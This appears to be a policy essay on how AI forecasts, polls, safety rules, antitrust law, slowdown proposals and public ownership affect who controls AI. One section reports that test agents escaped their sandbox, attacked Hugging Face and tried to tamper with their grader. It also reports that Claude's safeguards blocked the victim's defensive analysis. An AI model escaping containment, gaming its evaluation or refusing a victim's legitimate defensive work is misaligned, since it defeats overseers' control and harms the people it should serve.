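*AI 2027* disclaims any intention to have this kind of effect. A footnote acknowledges that people sometimes mix prediction and recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, but says the writers are "emphatically" not doing this and hope that what they depict won't happen. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo adds that he and his co-authors chose the events as their best guess and didn't write the scenario with any particular lesson in mind. The denial is believable, but it only covers what they intended, and readers can act on a forecast in ways its writers would hate.

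More than a million people read *AI 2027* in its first few weeks, including Vice-President JD Vance, according to Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* says more cautiously that Vance "appeared to reference" it in a May 2025 interview. In that interview, Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read the paper by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had been a guest shortly before.

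Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if China didn't pause too, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Some readers took this as proof that a warning about safety had come across as a warning about China. Others were encouraged that a vice-president hadn't dismissed a pause.

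Vance's answer meets only one of the three conditions. He apparently knew the scenario, but he didn't give it as a reason for any decision, and his views hardly depended on it. In February 2025, two months before it came out, he told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In January, Trump had signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The scenario may have made Vance more willing to discuss loss of control, but nobody has identified an American policy that would have been different without it.

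There is no good evidence that *AI 2027* changed companies' plans either, and Kokotajlo doubted that it affected them much. Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That resembles the scenario, but companies were trying to automate research before Kokotajlo's team described it. He says that many people at AI companies expect something like *AI 2027* and are too busy working towards it to write about it.

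If AI 2027 did influence a government, it could lead to more concentrated control even if officials agreed with its authors. In the happier of the scenario's two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five American companies behind the leader and sells most of their compute to the leader. An official who wanted to follow that safer path could easily conclude that safety requires a single developer.

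Around the beginning of 2026, the authors also moved their estimate for fully autonomous coding to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034. Frequent revisions make readers less likely to treat a forecast as inevitable, but they may reach fewer people than the original did.

### Warnings that the government will take over

In December 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss that Biden administration officials had advised him, in meetings that spring, not to fund AI start-ups, because the government planned to work closely with two or three large companies and protect them from competition. If the officials said this, they were close to the Ohio commission's mistake of treating a forecast about how many companies could succeed as a reason to keep others out.

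No transcript of the meetings is public, and the administration's published advice was different. In July 2024 the Commerce Department recommended monitoring open-weight models for danger but not restricting them for now. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, so he had an interest in opposing rules that favoured large companies.

Andreessen's beliefs about the officials' plans probably affected his politics. In July 2024 he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, endorsed Trump, citing AI policy, the treatment of cryptocurrency and a proposed tax on unrealized investment gains. Andreessen might have backed Trump for the other two reasons alone. If his fear that officials would protect a few AI companies did make the difference, it worked against central control, since Trump later revoked Biden's AI order.

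By June 2026, people close to Trump feared a government takeover of AI. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and spy agencies, warned on a technology talk show that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Karp had been telling other executives so for six months. He was trying to prevent nationalization by getting them to stop boasting that AI had let them dismiss most of their staff, especially when the real reason was competition.

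David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, opposed Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to put half of each of the largest AI companies into public ownership. But he could see why even conservatives liked it, because he thought AI executives had hyped the technology's dangers without explaining its benefits. In *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, Ma (2026) quotes him as saying that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had begun to retract predictions of massive job losses, but that "the damage to public trust is done".

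Trump partly confirmed this the same day, when he told reporters that Americans might receive a share in AI companies and that "by doing that, they're going to like it better". So he gave public dislike of AI as a reason for the policy. Some of that dislike may come from executives' warnings, but people could also be reacting to layoffs, data centres and their own experience of AI.

Other evidence suggests that the idea didn't depend on public alarm. Altman had pitched a government stake to Trump in early 2025, more than a year before Sanders announced his bill. The Cato Institute estimated that the administration already held stakes in roughly 20 private companies, including mining and chip firms whose executives hadn't warned that their products could cause a catastrophe. Trump might therefore have wanted stakes in AI companies even without public alarm about AI.

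It is equally hard to tell whether the warnings of nationalisation changed anything. Altman and Amodei softened their claims about jobs, as Karp and Sacks would have wanted, but their companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them another reason to sound less alarming. The government hadn't taken over any AI developer by December 2026, but nothing yet shows that Karp's campaign prevented it.

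### Who gains when people call AI inevitable

Some critics worry less about particular forecasts than about the general habit of calling AI inevitable. In a Carnegie Council interview, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, says people treat AI like the weather, as if they could decide whether to take an umbrella but couldn't stop the rain. She thinks this is wrong because people build AI and could build it differently or not at all. She is especially worried about policymakers who think they can only deal with the consequences. In her view, the story of inevitability suits the technology executives who want to keep control of AI's development.

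In the Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan describes how forecasts of AGI might fulfil themselves. In his account, investors fund the leading companies because AGI seems near, researchers join those companies for the money and prestige, and governments delay regulation for fear of handicapping their own firms. Other kinds of AI lose staff and funding, so the future increasingly resembles the forecast. He thinks a date five to 20 years away is particularly useful to developers because it is close enough to justify spending now and far enough away to postpone accountability.

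OpenAI's history supports part of this. Altman began his first email to Musk by saying he believed nobody could stop AI, and concluded that they should build it themselves. Musk reasoned similarly in 2026, saying that he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to, and that one could either be sad about it or "join the club". Both gave inevitability as a reason for taking part, and each new developer makes AI harder to stop.

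But Altman treated only the arrival of AI as inevitable. He thought he could still influence who controlled it, which is why he wanted a rival to Google. His belief that AI was coming therefore helped to make central control less likely. Dignum and O'Sullivan mostly criticise the claim that AGI is coming whatever people do, and someone could reject that criticism and still agree with them that central control is a choice.

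O'Sullivan is less convincing about what developers gain. He writes that warnings of catastrophe let them pose as humanity's guardians and so justify huge investment and minimal regulation. Yet he also notes that Biden's 2023 order placed its strongest duties on the developers of the largest models. Sacks, who also objects to the warnings, thinks they encourage the public to demand government ownership. Both could be right if alarming forecasts attract investment first and government intervention later.

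If someone stands to gain from a forecast, that is a reason to check it, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. Some of the people issuing warnings have also acted against their own financial interests. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

Avoiding discussion of central control would also be dangerous, as OpenAI's early history shows. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they had not seriously considered what would happen if they succeeded, because the question had seemed "so hubristic". They also admitted that the prospect of making money in two or three years had kept them from pressing him about control. While they avoided the subject, they came close to giving Musk initial control of the company, and they refused only after thinking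 about where that might lead.

Their warning was useful partly because it was specific. It named a person, a company structure and a danger, and it came before anyone had signed, when they could still choose another structure. Aschenbrenner's statement that in a few years "The Project will be on" gives a reader who dislikes the idea much less to act on. He could have listed the decisions that would lead to a government project and who would have to make them. Critics of inevitability and people who fear being unprepared could both support forecasts that included such a list.

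Kokotajlo has tried to get more people to write detailed scenarios, including people who think AI will turn out fine. He particularly wants them to explain who would decide AI's goals and how that decision could be democratic. When he spoke to Sun, his team's contest had drawn about 15 entries, most of them poor. He was also working on two new endings for *AI 2027* that would show what might happen if governments followed his team's recommendations.

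## What the public demands of AI, and how each demand changes who controls it

Most people express what they want from AI by voting, answering polls and paying for subscriptions. Americans tell pollsters that they want AI to be safe, and many also want a say in how it develops. They and their employers also pay for more capable models. Each of these demands can change who controls AI, though not always in the way the public would like.

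### What Americans say about the pace of AI

In an Associated Press-NORC poll of American adults published on 8 October 2026, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said the pace was "about right", and 8% said it was "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

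The percentages depend partly on which answers people can choose. In February, 63% of adults told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing "too quickly", almost the same share as in October. But Pew also counted people who weren't sure (16%), and only 19% called the pace about right (Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026)). Some of the people who told AP-NORC that the pace was fine may therefore have had no firm opinion.

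In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one. It also cited a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A person who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably be somewhat concerned, so this result is less drastic than it sounds.

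Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026.

The parties may be moving apart, though. In a YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said so. Trump publicly rejected a slowdown in September, and some Republicans may have followed him. The polls came from different pollsters, so differences in method could explain part of the change.

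People who want more safety don't agree on who should provide it. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, 80% of whom preferred careful development to rapid development. Asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. An official could cite the 80% to support almost any arrangement, from industry self-policing to a central project.

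### How safety rules affect small developers

Testing a model for dangerous abilities, writing a risk report and paying an auditor can cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion and 50% for one that takes in $20 million.

Real bills can be much larger. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is about 0.4% a year of the $47 billion in annualised revenue that Lichtenberg gives for Anthropic in May, but ten times the revenue of the smaller company in the example.

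In the entry formula, compliance adds to the fixed cost, F. A rule that adds $10 million makes almost no difference at the frontier, where training costs billions. But in a hypothetical market for specialised models that cost $20 million each to build, the same rule raises F by half. If S/F was 36 before the rule, it drops to 24, and the market supports three developers instead of five. Flat compliance costs are therefore most dangerous to developers behind the frontier, who supply the "good enough" models and might one day catch up with the leaders.

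A law can avoid much of this by exempting small developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose proposals prompted much of the argument about regulation in late 2026, wants fewer hurdles for small companies away from the frontier, according to Lawfare. The difficulty is choosing the threshold:

- A limit on training compute is easy to measure, but as training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model may fall below it.
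- A limit based on what a model can do follows the danger more closely, but a developer has to pay for tests to find out whether the law applies. The government could run those tests at public expense.
- A limit on revenue or staff protects start-ups, but it also exempts a tiny company with a dangerous model. A growing company then faces the whole bill in the year it crosses the line, unless the duties phase in gradually.

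Thresholds can also protect large developers. Under a bill promoted by Anthropic, regulators would block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. That threshold would leave most decisions about release with the developer. The journalist Spencer Ackerman objects to the bill in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), describing the threshold as permission to kill up to 50 people. His description goes too far, because a company could still have to pay for smaller harms in court.

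Legal liability burdens small companies less, because a developer pays only if its model does harm and a court holds it responsible. But it works badly for disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. If a company worth $100 million releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, the expected damage is $100 million, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 million. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers would probably demand many of the same expensive tests.

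Control of AI could also become more concentrated if obeying the rules protected developers from lawsuits, because a large company could in effect buy immunity for a fixed price that its smaller rivals couldn't afford. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage in which Amodei rejects such protection. He says that companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI law.

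### The Hugging Face break-in and the call to slow down

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 turned the general wish for safety into a specific proposal. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, most of them running an unreleased research model, were being tested on how well they could exploit software flaws. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes how the agents escaped their closed test environment and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face's systems, and agents also tried to tamper with the system grading them. OpenAI then paused some of its training and its work on the Astra model.

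When Hugging Face was attacked, it had trouble using leading American models to defend itself. According to The American Conservative, Claude's safeguards against hacking prevented the company from using it to analyse the attack, so it used GLM, an open-weight model. The safeguards were meant to stop attackers, but they left the victim needing a model that no developer could withhold.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly, partly because AI was speeding up its own development. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in July, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers. Now, he argued, even an extra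 year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google DeepMind responded favourably that day.

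Governments were less enthusiastic about the proposal. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leadership dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out a tension in the plan, which would have America both slow down and widen its lead over China through export controls. The article also casts doubt on whether anyone could verify a limit on self-improvement. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

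By the end of November, Amodei wanted legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He proposes five principles for a law, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out:

- Developers would assess risks before they started training or using a frontier model internally, as well as before releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
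- Government bodies or approved auditors would test models, and the authorities could block one that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would have access close to that of employees.
- A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the authorities could extend the wait.
- The authorities could stop the training or release of a model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities.

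Under this plan, developers would still own their models, but officials would gain legal power over releasing them and some decisions about building them. That is much more power than the informal influence officials had gained by the summer.

### The cartel charge

David Sacks answered the first essay with "go ahead" in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier and can slow down whenever they like, and he saw Amodei's request for a limited antitrust waiver as an attempt to form a cartel. The two companies already have a reason to be careful, because they risk expensive lawsuits and customers dislike unpredictable models.

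The charge rests on the economic argument that developers spend enormous sums on training largely because their rivals do. If all of them agreed to train less, each would save money without losing customers to the others, and customers would pay the same for models that improve more slowly. The agreement would last only if members couldn't cheat and newcomers couldn't overtake them. The American Conservative therefore describes outside evaluators as a way to police a cartel, and compares them with the published rates that nineteenth-century railways used to stop one another from offering secret discounts.

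The magazine also claims that regulation would strangle start-ups, yet it compares Amodei's focus on frontier developers with a 1930s plan that covered only companies with at least 50 employees. A rule that exempts small companies can't strangle them while they are small. The better criticism is that the rule would begin to apply to a start-up just as the company became a serious competitor.

Evaluators don't have to serve a cartel either, but it matters who employs them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors answer to the government, whereas Anthropic pays Accenture. Sacks and The American Conservative also question the independence of METR, which takes no money from AI companies. The magazine objects that one of METR's funders was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. A public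 body could choose the evaluators and bill developers.

AI labs that agree to pause risk breaking American competition law. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, usually including agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", which means that judges don't consider the reasons for them. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court might see an agreed pause this way. He says that firm commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more effective, but are also the best evidence that competitors have made an illegal agreement.

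Companies that agree to delay AI might not be able to defend the agreement in an antitrust case by appealing to safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues, however, that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. A catastrophe could destroy more of the market than a delay would, but a court would have to believe that the danger was serious and that the agreement reduced it.

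Competitors have also agreed to be less careful. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers could likewise agree on minimum safety standards and then agree not to exceed them.

On 18 September, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies that make them, claiming that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers object to a private agreement between the companies, but accept that each company may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask Congress for a law or an exemption.

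Few officials want to grant an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley ruled it out, and Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former Justice Department officials think existing law already allows genuine cooperation on safety. For instance, companies may share technical information about cyberattacks, but the guidance allowing this doesn't clearly cover agreements about how fast to develop AI. Altman also said OpenAI could begin without an exemption.

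Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at a specified level of capability, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Antitrust law therefore gives people who want an effective slowdown a reason to seek it from the government. A company can slow down alone without legal trouble, but that achieves little if its rivals carry on. Companies can achieve more by agreeing to slow down together, but they risk years in court. Congress can bind all of them at once, which would give officials more control over private developers.

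### Who gains from a slowdown

Anthropic partly followed Sacks's advice by postponing the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to make the next one more capable. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is plausible, since other developers didn't have to wait and Anthropic continued its smaller experiments, but two or three days would give safety researchers little extra time.

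A slowdown by the leader spreads control more than it delays danger. If a follower is three months behind and keeps its pace while the leader stops for six weeks, the gap shrinks to six weeks. If everyone slowed equally, the present order would remain. A slowdown that applied to American developers but not Chinese ones would favour the Chinese, which is why Amodei wants to combine it with restrictions on chips and distillation. That combination gives critics some reason to suspect that the present leaders would stay ahead.

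If the developer released the model during the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, a rival could buy access and use the model for its own AI research before the developer could, unless the rule also covered customers. This is close to Jeremy Howard's suggestion, quoted in Willison (2026), that the leading developer should give up using its best model for frontier research while everyone else gets access. Howard doesn't want a slowdown, but he argues that a developer worried about runaway progress should restrict itself before it restricts others.

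### A say through votes and lawsuits

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

These votes gave local people power over part of the AI supply chain, which polls and petitions rarely do. A town can block a data centre, but it can't decide what a model will refuse to do or who may use it. If many towns refuse, compute becomes scarcer and existing data centres become more valuable. A company that owns a lot of capacity may then gain an advantage over one that rents it. Large developers can also build in another state or country.

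Many voters might accept a data centre if it cost them nothing. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% would support one in their area, but support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill and to 12% if it would add $50. Developers could probably win some of these people over by paying for the extra electricity, which would settle a fair grievance without changing who controls AI.

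On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own leaders, who have warned that AI could threaten humanity. The suit puts the companies in a strange position, because the subscribers who sued in September argue that it is illegal for the companies to agree to slow down.

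If the nonprofits won, a court would gain power over what these companies build, at least for a time. The judge would have to decide which models counted as too advanced and when the danger had passed, questions that legislators are better placed to answer. The order would bind only the companies in the case, so others, including Chinese developers, could catch up. Even an unsuccessful suit might lead executives to say less about the dangers of AI, because their warnings can be used as evidence against them.

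### Whether public ownership spreads control

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, which they would pay in shares. Lichtenberg reports that a public fund would hold the shares and give Americans dividends, voting rights and seats on company boards. The fund would spread any income from AI, but OpenAI's internal documents projected total losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, so dividends might take years to arrive.

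How much control the fund would gain depends on how many votes each share carries. A fund with half of a company's shares would usually have enormous influence. But if the founders held a fifth of the shares with ten votes each, and every other share had one vote, the fund would have only about 18% of the votes. The bill's promise of voting rights would mean little if a company could respond by issuing shares with extra votes to its founders.

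Control also depends on who votes on the public's behalf. If the president appointed the fund's managers, the White House would gain influence over every large developer. Fund members elected by the public for long, staggered terms would be harder for one president to control. Citizens could also vote directly on a few important questions, such as whether a company may sell AI for domestic surveillance, but they couldn't sensibly vote on every release.

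A single fund would have another centralising effect, because it would own half of several rivals. When OpenAI takes a customer from Anthropic today, OpenAI's shareholders gain. A fund that owned half of both companies would gain little, and it might prefer them to stop cutting prices and duplicating each other's training runs. Giving the shares to several independent funds would reduce this problem if each fund owned shares in only some of the companies.

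Public ownership can also make a government less willing to regulate. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in its latest funding round. If the fund owned half of a company of that value, a safety decision that lowered the share price by 10% would cost the public about $48 billion on paper. Officials would face pressure from the fund's beneficiaries as well as from the company.

In June, Trump suggested public stakes in AI companies, which he said would make Americans "a partnership in this revolution". He didn't say whether Americans would get voting rights, and a stake negotiated by the White House wouldn't have to give them any. It could instead give the president more power over the companies.

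In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders would nationalise the two companies only if they failed in the financial markets. The companies' research arms would become national laboratories under Congress, and local or regional utilities would own the data centres, as some already own power stations. Schneier and Sanders note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

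This design would spread control of compute but probably concentrate control of the models, because two independent developers would become part of one government and Congress would set both their budgets. But if OpenAI or Anthropic collapsed instead, a giant technology company might buy its staff and models, which would also leave fewer independent developers. Public laboratories that published their models' weights could be less centralised than that.

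Ackerman wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to seize AI companies without paying their owners, and to do so without waiting for a collapse. He considers AI a question of sovereignty and distrusts the executives who control it. The Constitution's requirement of compensation and the limits of the Act are both obstacles to his plan. The plan is also in tension with his own concern that AI is becoming part of the security state, because seizure would give the models to the government that runs it.

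By itself, public ownership moves control from companies to the state. It spreads control only if the law divides it, for instance by giving different people the power to appoint managers, approve releases and investigate abuse. Otherwise, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests, the public could lose a check on the government. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's demands because its directors didn't work for the government. If officials had controlled half the votes, they might not have needed to threaten the company.

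### How demand for better AI pays for larger models

The public spends money on AI while telling pollsters that it is worried about it. In the Fox News survey, 48% of voters used AI at least monthly, and 63% were extremely or very worried about it. Many voters must belong to both groups.

People can reasonably, and without hypocrisy, want everyone's AI to improve more slowly while buying the best model available, just as a driver can support a lower speed limit while keeping up with traffic. Someone who cancels a $20 monthly subscription loses a useful tool, while Anthropic loses about one two-hundred-millionth of its $47 billion in annualised revenue. A business that gives up AI may also fall behind competitors that keep it.

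These purchases pay for the next generation of models. Dean Ball explains, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink. If a model costs $3 billion and has four months before margins shrink, it has to earn $750 million a month beyond its running costs. If a safety review takes up one of those months, the model has to earn $1 billion a month in the other three. A company with large reserves can survive the delay more easily than a newcomer, so delays can concentrate the industry even when the review itself costs nothing.

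Demand for better models also helps keep several developers at the frontier. Customers who switch to the best model reward any company that overtakes the leader, and the prospect of winning them attracts investors. But these customers also push every serious competitor to spend more, as in Sutton's account of competition on quality. Armed forces add to the demand, and they usually want models that the public can't use.

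Ball also argues that investors are paying for $100 billion data centres because they expect the companies to sell AI to a global market, and that they wouldn't do so if a government limited the companies to a hundred customers. The largest developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to give many people access to their models. Those people's payments then help the same few developers build the next models.

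### OpenAI's promise to decentralise power

OpenAI presents this wide access as a way to decentralise power. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) described one possible future in which a handful of companies use and control superintelligence, and another in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". OpenAI says it prefers the second and aims to put "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible.

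Access to AI does give people some power. A small business can do work that once required a large staff, and a patient can prepare better questions for a doctor. If people lost access while governments and large companies kept it, the gap in power would surely widen.

But OpenAI can change, limit or withdraw its models, and its users can't stop it. Most users had to wait for GPT-5.6 after the government asked for a limited launch. OpenAI decided on its own, seemingly for good reasons, not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned after it fell short in alignment tests. A billion users had no part in either decision. Similarly, Hugging Face's engineers could reach Claude in July but couldn't use it for what they needed.

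Developers use their newest models privately before releasing them, so the gap between their AI and the public's can grow even when the public has wide access to the previous model.

Altman partly recognises this. He writes that access isn't enough and that democratic processes, not only companies, should settle "key decisions about AI". But he names no decision that an outside body could make against OpenAI's wishes. He also leaves open the option of giving users less freedom in return for more safety, without saying who would decide when.

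OpenAI's commitment would be more convincing if the company couldn't easily reverse it. OpenAI could give an elected or randomly chosen public panel a binding vote on certain uses of its models, or let users take their stored history to another provider. Publishing a model's weights would give people the most control, but OpenAI could never recall a dangerous model. Until OpenAI gives up at least one such decision, its principles mostly describe wider use of AI rather than decentralised power.

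### Whether calling AI inevitable changes what people want

If forecasts of central control make people give up, support for regulation should fall when people hear that central control is inevitable. None of the polls described here tests this. The Fox News question comes closest to testing whether talk of a race changes opinion. It asked respondents to choose between a careful approach and rapid development "to stay ahead of countries like China", and only about two in ten chose rapid development. But every respondent heard the same wording, so the result doesn't show how many answers changed because the question mentioned China.

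A proper experiment would divide people into groups at random. One group might read that a few companies will inevitably control AI, another that AI is a race with China, and a third that the outcome depends on laws not yet written. The researchers would ask all three the same question about regulation. They would need about 1,500 people in each group, more than the whole Fox News sample, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in support from 65% to 60%. They should also ask what people are willing to do, since someone may still support regulation but decide there's no point in campaigning for it.

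In an interview that accompanied the AP-NORC poll, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who feared that self-driving trucks would take his job, said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A poll that asked him only about the pace of AI would not have recorded this feeling that he had no control. One interview can't show how common the feeling is, or whether forecasts caused it.

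The main policies and kinds of spending would probably affect control as follows:

| Demand | Policy or spending | Likely effect on control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | The same compliance duties for every developer | Fewer small developers, with little change at the frontier |
| Safety | Duties for frontier developers only, with power to block models | More release authority for the government, with room for small developers to grow |
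| Safety | Liability for harm | Little direct change, and weak protection against disasters |
| Safety | A slowdown by one leading developer | A smaller lead over its followers |
| Safety | A slowdown agreed by all the leaders | Present leaders stay ahead if the agreement also holds back followers |
| A say | Local votes against data centres | Towns can block sites, but companies with existing compute may gain |
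| A say | A court order to halt development | A judge gains power over the companies sued, and others can catch up |
| A say | A public fund with half the shares | Income spreads, while control goes to whoever casts the fund's votes |
| A say | Nationalisation | Control moves to the state unless the law divides it |
| More capable AI | Subscriptions and business spending | More people use AI, while a few developers can afford to build the best models |
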